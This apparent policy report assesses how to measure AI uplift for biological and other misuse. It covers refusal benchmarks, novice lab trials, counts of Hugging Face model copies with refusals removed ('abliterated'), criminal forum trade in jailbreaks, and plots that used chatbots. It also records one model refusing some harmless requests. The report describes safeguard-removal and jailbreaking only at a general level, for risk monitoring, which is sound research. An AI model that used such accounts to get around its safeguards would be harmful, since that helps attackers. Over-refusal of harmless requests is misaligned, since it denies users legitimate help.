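Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material change relative to comparable open-weight models. OpenAI reasoned about gpt-oss partly in the same way. Both judgements may be correct, but neither measures how much more help a novice could get from the best open model in November 2026 than in August 2025. Bengio and colleagues warn that such increases can compound.

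### Refusals

A model's knowledge matters less if the model refuses to share it. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in 52 models from ten developers. Its benchmark contains 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse from the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Each model received each request ten times.

The best closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the high-risk requests. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b refused the most, at 47.1%, followed by the smaller gpt-oss model at 37.1% and GLM-5.2 at 33.4%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6%. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused less than 30% of the high-risk requests, but it was among the few models that also refused a noticeable share of the harmless ones, between 2% and 5%.

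Similarly, CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than US models. Neither CAISI nor Marshall and colleagues checked whether the answers were right, so a low refusal rate in these tests doesn't show that a model's help is any good.

Some newer open models refuse high-risk requests more often. In Reflection's own run of BioTIER, Beam refused 64.6% of these requests and another open model, Muse Glimmer, refused 77.1%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because Reflection used different graders and fewer repetitions. Reflection measured a refusal rate of 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 14 points higher than Marshall and colleagues did.

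A new open-weight model's refusal rate, whether high or low, is a weak warning signal because even users who leave the refusals in place can switch to another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk requests, and adding five other models raised the total only to 388, so one more permissive or cautious release changes little. Operators of closed models, by contrast, can tighten safeguards after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5% to 73.5% between the researchers' first run and a repeat on 2 July, but GPT-5.5's fell by 15 points, so adjustments do not always increase refusals.

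### Trials at a computer

Only a trial with human participants can measure uplift directly. One of the first prominent attempts was a planning study by RAND, a US research organisation, which published the final results in 2024. The study found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. This was reasonable evidence about those models but is little evidence about today's, and a planning study cannot test the physical work an attack would require.

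Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a large effect with models from mid-2025. Their 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had non-scientific backgrounds and answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each typically did one longer computer-based task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

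Participants with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of the model users said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

But models already pass several of these tests without human help. A novice who copies out a model's answer gets the model's score, so the trial partly measured the models a second time. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The study shows that a lack of background knowledge no longer keeps ordinary people from expert-level answers, but not that they could use those answers in a laboratory.

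The most recent planning trial compared two open models. Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI tested whether it gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning for a severe biological threat. The trial had 20 participants and no laboratory work, and Reflection describes it as not statistically significant. Because it compared two capable models, the trial provides evidence about Beam's marginal risk but cannot measure total uplift. Both groups might have planned far better than people with no model, and the trial would still have found no difference between them.

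### Trials in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to complete a common, harmless procedure that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it.

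If the model had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, and the researchers concluded that the procedure was too easy to separate the groups well. The results after a second attempt are harder to use because the paper reports three total successes for the internet group, but its own counts add up to two. The pilot's more lasting contribution is its account of where a model's help fails. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which the team tried with audio and video, repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

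*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course in using AI, but no instruction in the work itself. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

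The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The estimated uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

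The trial's results were imprecise because so few participants succeeded. Its designers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. On one task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing that success was rare, so it deserves less weight than the analysis they had committed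 to in advance.

Participants' opinions were more consistent with a small effect than a large one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, opinions of the models' usefulness fell among participants who had access to them and rose among those who did not.

### Why trials go out of date

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials, in biology and other fields. Some of the difficulties are familiar from medicine. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students and professionals, whose motives are different. A trial can cover only a few routes to harm, and one interviewee stressed that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

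Other problems are specific to AI. A company may update a closed model mid-trial without announcing it. Using an open-weight model would avoid this, because a researcher can keep one fixed copy throughout the trial. People in the group without AI may also use it anyway, since it is free and built into search engines. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) warns that they may do so after hours, or pick up AI advice from other participants. Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, and only four people in its internet group reported using them to study.

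Trial results go out of date, and nothing prevents this. Researchers can run a new model on an old test in an afternoon, but a new trial needs new participants, and by then the public has had more practice with AI. Interviewees also worried about a rising baseline, which one called a "boiling frog" problem. Federation of American Scientists (2026) discussions of AI and biology raised a similar concern that testing is falling behind the models, and that biology is especially hard to measure because practical skill matters.

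Active Site's trial shows how much the delay matters. It ended on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. CAISI assessed the open-weight GLM-5.2 as about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. People can now download models that are probably stronger than any the participants used, though a rating of general capability is only a rough guide to how useful a model is in a laboratory.

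### Whether hands-on skill is still the barrier

Experts disagree about how to interpret this gap between test scores and laboratory results. One view is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. Romero-Severson and colleagues hold that untrained people are often held back mainly by a lack of skill rather than knowledge. If so, a model can outscore every virologist on written tests, and a novice using it may still be unable to do the work. Hong and colleagues are more cautious but also conclude that strong test scores may overstate how much models help in a physical laboratory.

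In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND in December, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that treating tacit knowledge as a barrier to making biological weapons creates a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. In a preprint that June, they had argued that safety assessments wrongly assume that making biological weapons requires skills that are hard to write down. Harvard's Belfer Center also expects models to substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire, and calls this lowering of barriers the most immediate risk of misuse.

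The case of one successful bomb-maker doesn't show how often others try and fail, and its lessons may not carry over from chemistry to biology. It does show that an unusually persistent person can get through work that would defeat most people, and a catastrophe may need only one such person. Trials are badly suited to detecting what such a person could do, because they compare groups of paid volunteers who stop after four hours.

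Active Site's results partly support both sides. Five people without AI completed the core sequence in eight weeks with no human teacher, so the need for hands-on skill is not an absolute barrier, at least when someone else provides the laboratory and materials. Novices also did much better than expected at the task that specialists had thought would depend most on practical skill. Where people with models struggled badly, it was partly because the models gave wrong technical details. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes, but better text can help less with poor manual skill.

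On the other hand, more than 90% of both groups failed to complete the core sequence, in conditions far easier than an attacker would face. Participants did not have to buy anything, set up a laboratory, hide their work or combine the separate tasks into one project. The evidence therefore supports two claims that are often conflated in this dispute: practical difficulty still stopped most novices in 2025, and that year's models had not clearly reduced it. It is unclear whether the models of late 2026 reduce it, and Brent and McKelvey are right that nobody should assume the answer from the earlier trials.

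### A result that would mark a real change

The clearest warning from this kind of evidence would be a randomised trial in which novices with an open-weight model completed a full sequence of harmless laboratory work much more often than novices with only the internet. If the internet group again succeeded about 6.6% of the time, a success rate of around 20% in the model group would be a reasonable warning threshold. That threefold increase would be above the upper end of the range consistent with Active Site's data for mid-2025 models. The trial should use an open-weight model that does not refuse requests, since a real attacker would use one.

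Such a trial is feasible but would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 100 people in each group. To detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would need about 320 in each group. A trial the size of Reflection's would miss either effect most of the time, which is why *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers state which effects their sample is too small to detect.

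Smaller, earlier changes would also be worth watching. If people using models began to succeed at the tasks where wrong technical details held them back in 2025, that would suggest one obstacle was weakening. Faster progress through the early steps would be a weaker warning sign, because Active Site already found signs of it without any rise in completed work.

A threefold rise would be strong evidence, since it would be much less likely if practical skill were still a firm barrier. It would not show whether anyone intended harm or could obtain dangerous materials, and the few known biological plots are separate evidence on those points. The result would also have to be published quickly. If a trial used a closed model and took six months to publish, as Active Site's did, open-weight models could have caught up before the result was published.

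## Copies of open models with their refusals removed

Researchers who want to run a laboratory trial with an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed can choose from thousands, most of them on Hugging Face. These uploads are public and can be counted, but the totals are easy to misread because most of the uploads are duplicates and many of the models are small. News reports present the rising totals as a sign of growing danger.

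### How researchers count the copies

The usual first step in finding these copies is to search for labels. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored", "abliterated" or "jailbreak". By September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. The search terms also included "roleplay", which fits models made for harmless interactive fiction too.

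A broader search finds more models but also more false matches. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a search that included Chinese and Japanese terms and everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. It returned 17,727 candidates. The company used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them into categories, and GPT-5 rejected 30.3% as false matches, leaving 12,360 repositories. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions by hand, so the number of errors among those 12,360 is unknown.

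Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced which models and datasets each model was built from. Many model pages list these. The researchers used this information to link 17,104 models in a graph, then trained a classifier to judge whether each model was unrestricted, based partly on its links. For example, an unrestricted model retrained on toxic text is probably still unrestricted, even if its page doesn't say so. On models whose status was already known, the classifier was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. It still depends on what uploaders disclose, so they can hide a model's origins by leaving them out.

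The next step is to separate originals from duplicates, because people often upload several versions of the same model, compressed to run on ordinary computers. Of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs found, 3,471 were original refusal-removed models, 8,164 were repackaged copies, and the rest were merged models and datasets. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so the total can shift noticeably when one uploader changes habits.

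Download figures give some idea of use, but Hugging Face publishes them per repository, not per person. Sokhansanj points out that someone who runs a model on a new machine may download it again, which raises the count. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve thousands of customers. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned its own refusal-removed model and sells access to it online. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models, found large, unexplained variations in historical download data, and its team has recorded the totals daily since July 2025.

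Finally, researchers test a sample of the models to see whether they really do comply with harmful requests.

### The totals since 2024

WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a news story from the US broadcaster NPR, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Another news report, Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), put the number at more than 6,500 in July. The research studies produced quite different totals.

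| Date | Total | What the total includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models labelled "abliterated" | WYSU |
| July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, including compressed copies | Lin and colleagues |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching a broad list of labels | Sokhansanj |
| March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, repackaged copies, merged models and 178 datasets | 10a Labs |
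| March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals only | 10a Labs |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models labelled "abliterated" | WYSU |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three labels | Stokel-Walker |

The figures for 2024 and May 2026 both use the label "abliterated", so the tenfold rise is a fair measure of how much more popular that label has become. But the label refers to a technique based on research from 2024, and people who used older methods gave their models other names. Part of the rise therefore probably reflects a switch from older methods to this one.

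The July figure is not comparable with the earlier figures in this series because it covers "abliterated", "uncensored" and a third label taken from the name of a removal tool. Counting three labels should give a much higher total than counting one, even on the same day. The apparent growth from 6,000 to 6,500 could be due entirely to the change in definition, or to differences in how the two searches worked.

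The best evidence of growth is the monthly number of new originals, which 10a Labs measured in the same way throughout. It averaged about 89 in the 22 months before November 2025 and about 338 in the following four and a half months. The jump coincided with the release of a tool that automates removing refusals, and by early 2026 this tool accounted for 54% of new originals. The remaining 46% would still be about 155 a month, well above the earlier rate. But 10a Labs could not identify the exact tool or technique behind more than a third of all originals, so some of those 155 may have come from the new tool.

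The number of people publishing originals also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. The greater ease of making these models is enough to explain this growth, even if no more people want to do harm than before. Models with their refusals removed remain a tiny part of Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. 10a Labs' total, excluding its 178 datasets, is about 0.46% of that number, or one repository in 220.

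### How often the copies comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. On average, the unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests and the modified ones with 80.0%. GPT-5 graded whether each answer complied, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

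Sokhansanj did not test the original of every modified model, so these averages do not compare the same models before and after modification. One of the five unmodified models complied with an unusually high 39% of requests. Without it, the unmodified average would be about 14%. Some of the 50 requests counted in the averages were unsafe only under particular laws, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty.

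Lin and colleagues tested modified models and their originals on 55 harmful requests. Abliterated models answered 68.0% of the requests, compared with 12.5% for their originals. Models retrained on unsuitable data answered 77.6%, compared with 20.6% for theirs. The researchers counted any reply without a known refusal phrase as an answer, so a useless reply could count. But two AI graders also rated how harmful the replies were, and those from the unrestricted models averaged more than 4 out of 5, compared with less than 2 for models with safeguards.

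Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) summarises a benchmark that is more relevant to catastrophic misuse because it is based on real terrorist uses of AI. The non-profit published the benchmark in July 2026, having put nearly 2,500 questions in total to 27 models, in English and without follow-up questions. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they began with a refusal but then answered. Two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Two models are too few to represent thousands of copies, but their results are broadly in line with those of the larger samples.

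Tech Against Terrorism also found that about a third of all responses gave "usable uplift", meaning more help than a person could easily find through a web search. This finding is based on the text of the answers, and the benchmark did not test what people could do with them. It covered only 26 of the 151 terrorist uses on the organisation's list, and the organisation calls the results a conservative minimum.

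These numbers overstate how much removing refusals adds, because unmodified models often comply too. In the terrorism benchmark, presenting a request as research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, and two unmodified models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom alongside the refusal-removed ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of the high-risk biology requests from Marshall and colleagues with its original training intact, so someone using it for biology would gain almost nothing from a refusal-removed copy.

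### What people use them for

Most of the known uses have little to do with mass-casualty attacks. Lin and colleagues sorted the models they studied by the purposes developers gave in tags and descriptions, and some models had several. The largest group, with 5,056 models, was for uncensored content in general, while 3,446 models were for adult role-play, 2,369 for adult storytelling and 413 for offensive cybersecurity.

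Applications built on these models follow a similar pattern. The same researchers found 52 websites that ran on unrestricted open models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 32 relevant listings on three criminal forums, 20 of which promoted applications. One role-play service with more than 14,000 active users reportedly hosted prompts connected with child sexual abuse.

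Estimates of how many applications are malicious vary widely. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious, though only nine of the 1,643 were dedicated malware generators. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 GitHub applications by hand and classified only 14 (6%) as explicitly malicious, all of them for adult role-play or storytelling. The 10a Labs sample is newer and larger, but an AI model classified it without human checks, and 10a Labs also counted content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards as malicious.

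People who make and use these models also give legitimate reasons for doing so. Noam Schwartz, the head of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they can help catch criminals and aid cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, said police could use them to simulate possible attacks. Some users want to remove political censorship rather than safety training. In *Please tell me that HF doesn't actually humour reports from PRC nationalists*, Nafnlaus (2025) objected to a complaint about a dataset made to remove Chinese censorship from models.

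WYSU reports that the developer of one popular removal tool sees AI models as tools for finding and processing information, much like search engines, and believes a few large companies should not decide what everyone may ask. The developer also argues that if only powerful organisations have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. This worry has some basis, since Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected.

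Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering ready-made copies to everyone. He is probably right that free distribution mainly helps people with less skill. The defenders' case is convincing about ordinary users, and it is a good reason not to treat each new upload as a threat. But the concern about rare attackers remains, because they can download the same files as everyone else.

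### Sharper measures

The total number of copies has a diagnostic value close to 1, because it rises after any popular release. It also omits copies that people keep private, as a careful attacker probably would. Most counts cover only Hugging Face, so they miss public copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they studied had also spread to at least one of five other hosting sites.

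A better measure would start with the capability of the original model. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of uploads had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on home computers. A thousand more copies of such models would matter less than one good copy of GLM-5.3, which matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. In November, Stokel-Walker found copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 on Hugging Face that their uploaders advertised as unrestricted. The uploader of one GLM-5.3 copy reported that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Separately, Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions and found that it then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

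Researchers still need to test whether such copies keep the original's skills. Sokhansanj concludes that attackers need not choose between a capable model and an unrestricted one, partly because only 3.2% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense. That low rate shows that the models could still write coherent answers, but it doesn't measure whether they were still as good at difficult technical work. Testers could check this for hacking by running a refusal-removed copy of GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and comparing its score with the original's.

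Another useful measure is the number of days between a model's release and the first working copy without refusals. Hugging Face records when each repository was created, so this is easy to calculate, but none of the studies above publishes it as a series. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 copy in early October. Z.ai had released the weights at the end of August, so someone made that copy within about six weeks, and the first copy may well have appeared much sooner.

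If this interval is normally a few days or weeks, it cannot fall much further, so observers would learn little from another short one. They would learn more from a long interval, which might mean that a developer had found a safeguard that is hard to remove. Someone would need to test the early copies, however, because an uploader can label a model "uncensored" without having removed its refusals.

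Downloads are closer to use than uploads are. The models in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million of a single popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Downloads were highly concentrated, with the top five accounts receiving 60.6% of them, according to the paper's detailed results. The abstract instead attributes over 60% to the top 5% of providers. This must be an error, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65, and the top 20 alone had 85.8% of the downloads.

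A model type's share of uploads can differ greatly from its share of downloads. Compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories in that study but only 10.1% of the downloads. Download totals also depend on which models a study counts. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. The two most popular models on their list, with 32 million downloads between them, are Mistral's own releases. These meet the study's definition of unrestricted, but they are not copies with their refusals removed.

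A more useful figure would be downloads of refusal-removed copies as a share of all downloads of the original model. When a new model is popular, both numbers rise, so the share stays roughly the same. If the share suddenly doubled for a highly capable model, popularity alone could not explain it. Investigators would still need to check for other causes, such as news coverage or an automated service, before treating the change as a warning.

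The purpose uploaders advertise for a copy can also be informative. Of the models that Lin and colleagues found in 2025, 413 (3.6%) were for offensive cybersecurity. By November 2026, Stokel-Walker had found copies of GLM-5.3 and a recent DeepSeek model advertised for cyberattacks. One uploader claimed to have tested a GLM-5.3 copy by generating working ransomware. Uploaders may exaggerate such claims to attract attention, and professional security testers also look for offensive tools. An advertised purpose is therefore much stronger evidence when independent tests confirm that the copy has the advertised skill and its downloads are rising unusually fast.

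| Measure | Why it is better than a raw total | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the original model | Ignores thousands of weak models | The copy may have lost some of the original's skill |
| Days from release to first working copy | Shows how long built-in safeguards last | Early copies may not work as advertised |
| Share of a model's downloads | Allows for the model's popularity | One person may download many times |
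| Copies advertised for a dangerous purpose | Gives some evidence of intended use | Uploaders exaggerate, and defenders use similar labels |

### Copies aimed at biology

None of these studies or news reports identifies a model with its refusals removed that was designed for biological weapons. Lin and colleagues reviewed 1,167 tags and grouped the relevant ones into ten categories of use, none of which was biological. The closest was medical advice and anatomy, with 390 models. 10a Labs' list of the main types of application doesn't include biology either.

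This is only weak evidence that no such models exist. Neither study searched for them separately, and both covered only what uploaders had chosen to publish. Someone working on a biological weapon would have good reason not to advertise it, and a hosting site would probably remove a model labeled for that purpose.

An attacker may not need a model specialized in biology. A general model with its refusals removed will answer biology questions too, and the best open-weight models already beat expert scores on written virology tests. Removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge, so a biology label would add little if the uploader had done nothing else. A copy that was also trained on specialist data about dangerous pathogens would be a much more serious sign. That training could restore knowledge the original developer had filtered out, so searches for hazardous copies should cover retraining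 datasets as well as model names.

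## Criminal and extremist forums, and plots that used AI

Counts of models with their refusals removed show what people can download, but not who wants these models or whether they help anyone do harm. For evidence of intent and actual use, researchers read criminal and extremist forums, study court cases, and rely on AI companies' reports about customers they have banned. So far, this evidence mainly concerns fraud, ordinary programming and conventional weapons, and mostly involves closed models.

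### How forum monitoring works

Researchers start by copying posts in bulk from forums that anyone can join. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from over 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a chatbot write software from plain-language instructions). They kept whole threads because a reply often makes little sense without the question above it. The search returned 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 had started since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

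Software then grouped the threads into 122 topics by their wording, and the researchers picked out 11 that concerned AI. To check the grouping, they looked at six boards devoted entirely to AI and found that the software had not assigned 43.7% of the threads there to any topic. A chart of AI topics over time can therefore miss much of the discussion, especially of new subjects.

Finally, people have to read the posts and decide what each one shows. For early warning, four codes would cover most of them.

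| Code | Typical post | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Questions about a tool, or speculation about the future of crime | Interest |
| Boast | A claim of success with no details that others could check | A wish for status, and perhaps some use |
| Sale | An advert for a chatbot, an account or a method | A seller who expects to find buyers |
| Working use | An account of a task, what went wrong and how the user fixed it | Some real ability |

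The share of posts under each code is more useful than the number of posts, because forums grow and shrink, but the shares are accurate only if the posts are coded correctly. Hughes and colleagues had an open-weight OpenAI model sort all 97,895 threads, which took four days. About 80% of the threads it picked out were relevant, but it put almost every one in the wrong category. It could not reliably distinguish someone using AI from someone just discussing it. The researchers based their conclusions on their own reading of 3,203 threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

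Few threads also describe working uses of AI, so even a small error rate can produce more false reports than real ones. If 100 threads in 100,000 describe such use, a classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 999 false reports. Only about one report in 12 will be real. A small rise in the rate of false reports could then look like a surge in criminal ability.

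### What criminals use AI for

Hughes and colleagues found much interest in AI but little disruption. Up to the end of 2025, AI had mainly helped with activities that criminals had already automated, such as filling spam websites with text, running social media bots and conducting romance scams. Skilled users saved time on routine programming. Beginners gained little, because they could not spot a chatbot's mistakes and ready-made scripts already did most of what they wanted. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software vulnerability.

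They later extended the study to 10 July 2026. By then forum members were using Claude heavily for programming, as the legitimate software industry was, though newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results. The sample of AI-related threads had grown from 97,895 to 175,290 in seven months, though some of that growth may come from changes in the underlying collection. When the researchers read the threads, they found mostly generic coding, fake offers of access to Claude, and complaints from people who had finished an AI-assisted project and couldn't make money from it, so a thread count alone would have caused undue alarm.

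In a second study, *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) found that mentions of AI were unevenly spread across nine fraud communities on one dark-web forum. They searched 373,024 posts and comments dating from 2018 to January 2026, and found AI terms in 1,102 (0.30%). The monthly number rose from 1.4 before the release of ChatGPT to 29.1 afterwards, but 62% of all mentions came from a single community devoted to hacking. In the two communities on exploiting banks and laundering money, where fraud turns into profit, only 8 of 17,698 posts and comments mentioned AI.

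Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI "saturates" the communities where criminals share knowledge. This seems too strong, since AI terms appeared in only about 1% of posts and comments even in the hacking community. But keyword counts can miss real use, because a fraudster who has a chatbot write a letter to a bank has no need to mention it on a forum.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examined more than 160 forum conversations from a seven-month period. According to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, the study found that adoption clustered in fraud, scams and the manipulation of victims. A small core of innovators was experimenting with automation, while a wider group tried out mainstream tools for drafting messages. The Cambridge researchers saw a similar pattern in a much larger collection.

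Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* reports that the security company Sophos found AI hacking tools increasingly offered on underground marketplaces. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found no serious malware or tools for sale that incorporated a language model. The findings may differ partly because Sophos also covered marketplaces and messaging apps. But Sophos was describing sellers' claims, and sellers have a strong incentive to add "AI" to an advert, so an increase in adverts is weak evidence of greater ability.

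### Criminal chatbots

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots that they claim are unrestricted and specially trained for crime. Most turn out to be ordinary models under a new name. Hughes and colleagues summarise an earlier study that found only eight underlying models across 212 criminal services, so few sellers can have built their own model.

When they withdrew one much-reported service, people who said they had developed it wrote that it was just an unrestricted chatbot running on a freely available open model, and that anyone could get the same results or better by manipulating ChatGPT. ReliaQuest, a security company, says the underground market concentrates on selling access to existing models because an effective offensive AI tool is expensive and difficult to build.

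There is no reliable figure for how many of these services were frauds that took payment and delivered nothing. Buyers' comments suggest that even the real ones were disappointing. In the Cambridge data, most posts about criminal chatbots were requests for free access or speculation about what the tools might do, and there was no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. Interest declined after early 2024, when forum members turned to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a mainstream model's safeguards.

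From late 2024, forum members complained that a new jailbreak for a mainstream chatbot usually lasted a week at most. This made open-weight models more attractive. Some members began sharing jailbreaks for models they could run on their own computers, which no company could patch, but they found these models slow, demanding to run and much less useful. The continuing trade in accounts for mainstream chatbots suggests that most criminals still preferred a closed model if they could get one.

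Forum members' preference for closed models may not last. The Cambridge data end on 10 July 2026, before the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 became available, so members were comparing closed models with open ones weaker than those available today. If open-weight models are now good enough, the trade in accounts for closed models should shrink and advice on running models privately should become more common.

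Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 forum listings, of which only 32 (0.2%) were about unrestricted open models. In 12 of those 32, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to a commercial criminal chatbot. Such instructions deserve more attention than adverts because the people posting them appear to have found a method that works and are sharing it.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of services that use AI to make sexual images of people without their consent could also indicate how well safeguards are working. Similarly, as long as people pay for unrestricted chatbot answers, safeguards are still causing them some inconvenience. A price that fell towards zero would suggest that free open-weight models had replaced paid services, although it could also mean that buyers had lost interest.

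### Extremist groups

There appears to be no public equivalent of the Cambridge study for extremist forums. Analysts have published individual examples, mostly about propaganda. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington think tank, cites reports that Islamic State's Khorasan branch has held AI courses for its propagandists since 2023. At least one group affiliated with al-Qaeda has reportedly offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI, along with a guide to using chatbots to radicalise recruits.

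*Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense by the defence analyst Ryan Brobst, says that Islamic State operatives have asked AI for help with home-made bombs and remote-controlled vehicles to deliver them. It also cites a study that found members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, using AI to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and design explosive devices.

There is very little public evidence about chemical and biological weapons. The examples above involve explosives and other conventional weapons, and CSIS notes that most terrorist organisations have historically shown limited interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was an exception. Intelligence agencies may have better information, but there is no public baseline for how often extremists discuss AI and pathogens.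 If ten such posts came to light next month, outside observers could not tell whether that was an increase.

### Recorded plots

Tech Against Terrorism tracks cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. By July 2026, it had recorded more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

"Linked" could cover anything from a bomb that would have failed without a chatbot's advice to a shooting by someone who had asked a chatbot a few questions beforehand. The relevant quantity is uplift. If AI raised each attacker's chance of success from 50% to 60%, it would account for one sixth of the expected deaths, or about 12 of the 70. If the attackers would have done the same without it, AI would account for none. Investigators can seldom tell which is closer to the truth, because they see only what happened with the chatbot's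 help.

The best-known cases involve ChatGPT. Breaking Defense reports that police called the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known incident in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The perpetrator of a Canadian school shooting in February 2026 allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand. According to CSIS, India's National Investigation Agency alleges in a charge sheet that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about making a device from both YouTube and ChatGPT. Even if the allegation is true, it does not show whether ChatGPT gave the suspect any information that the videos had not.

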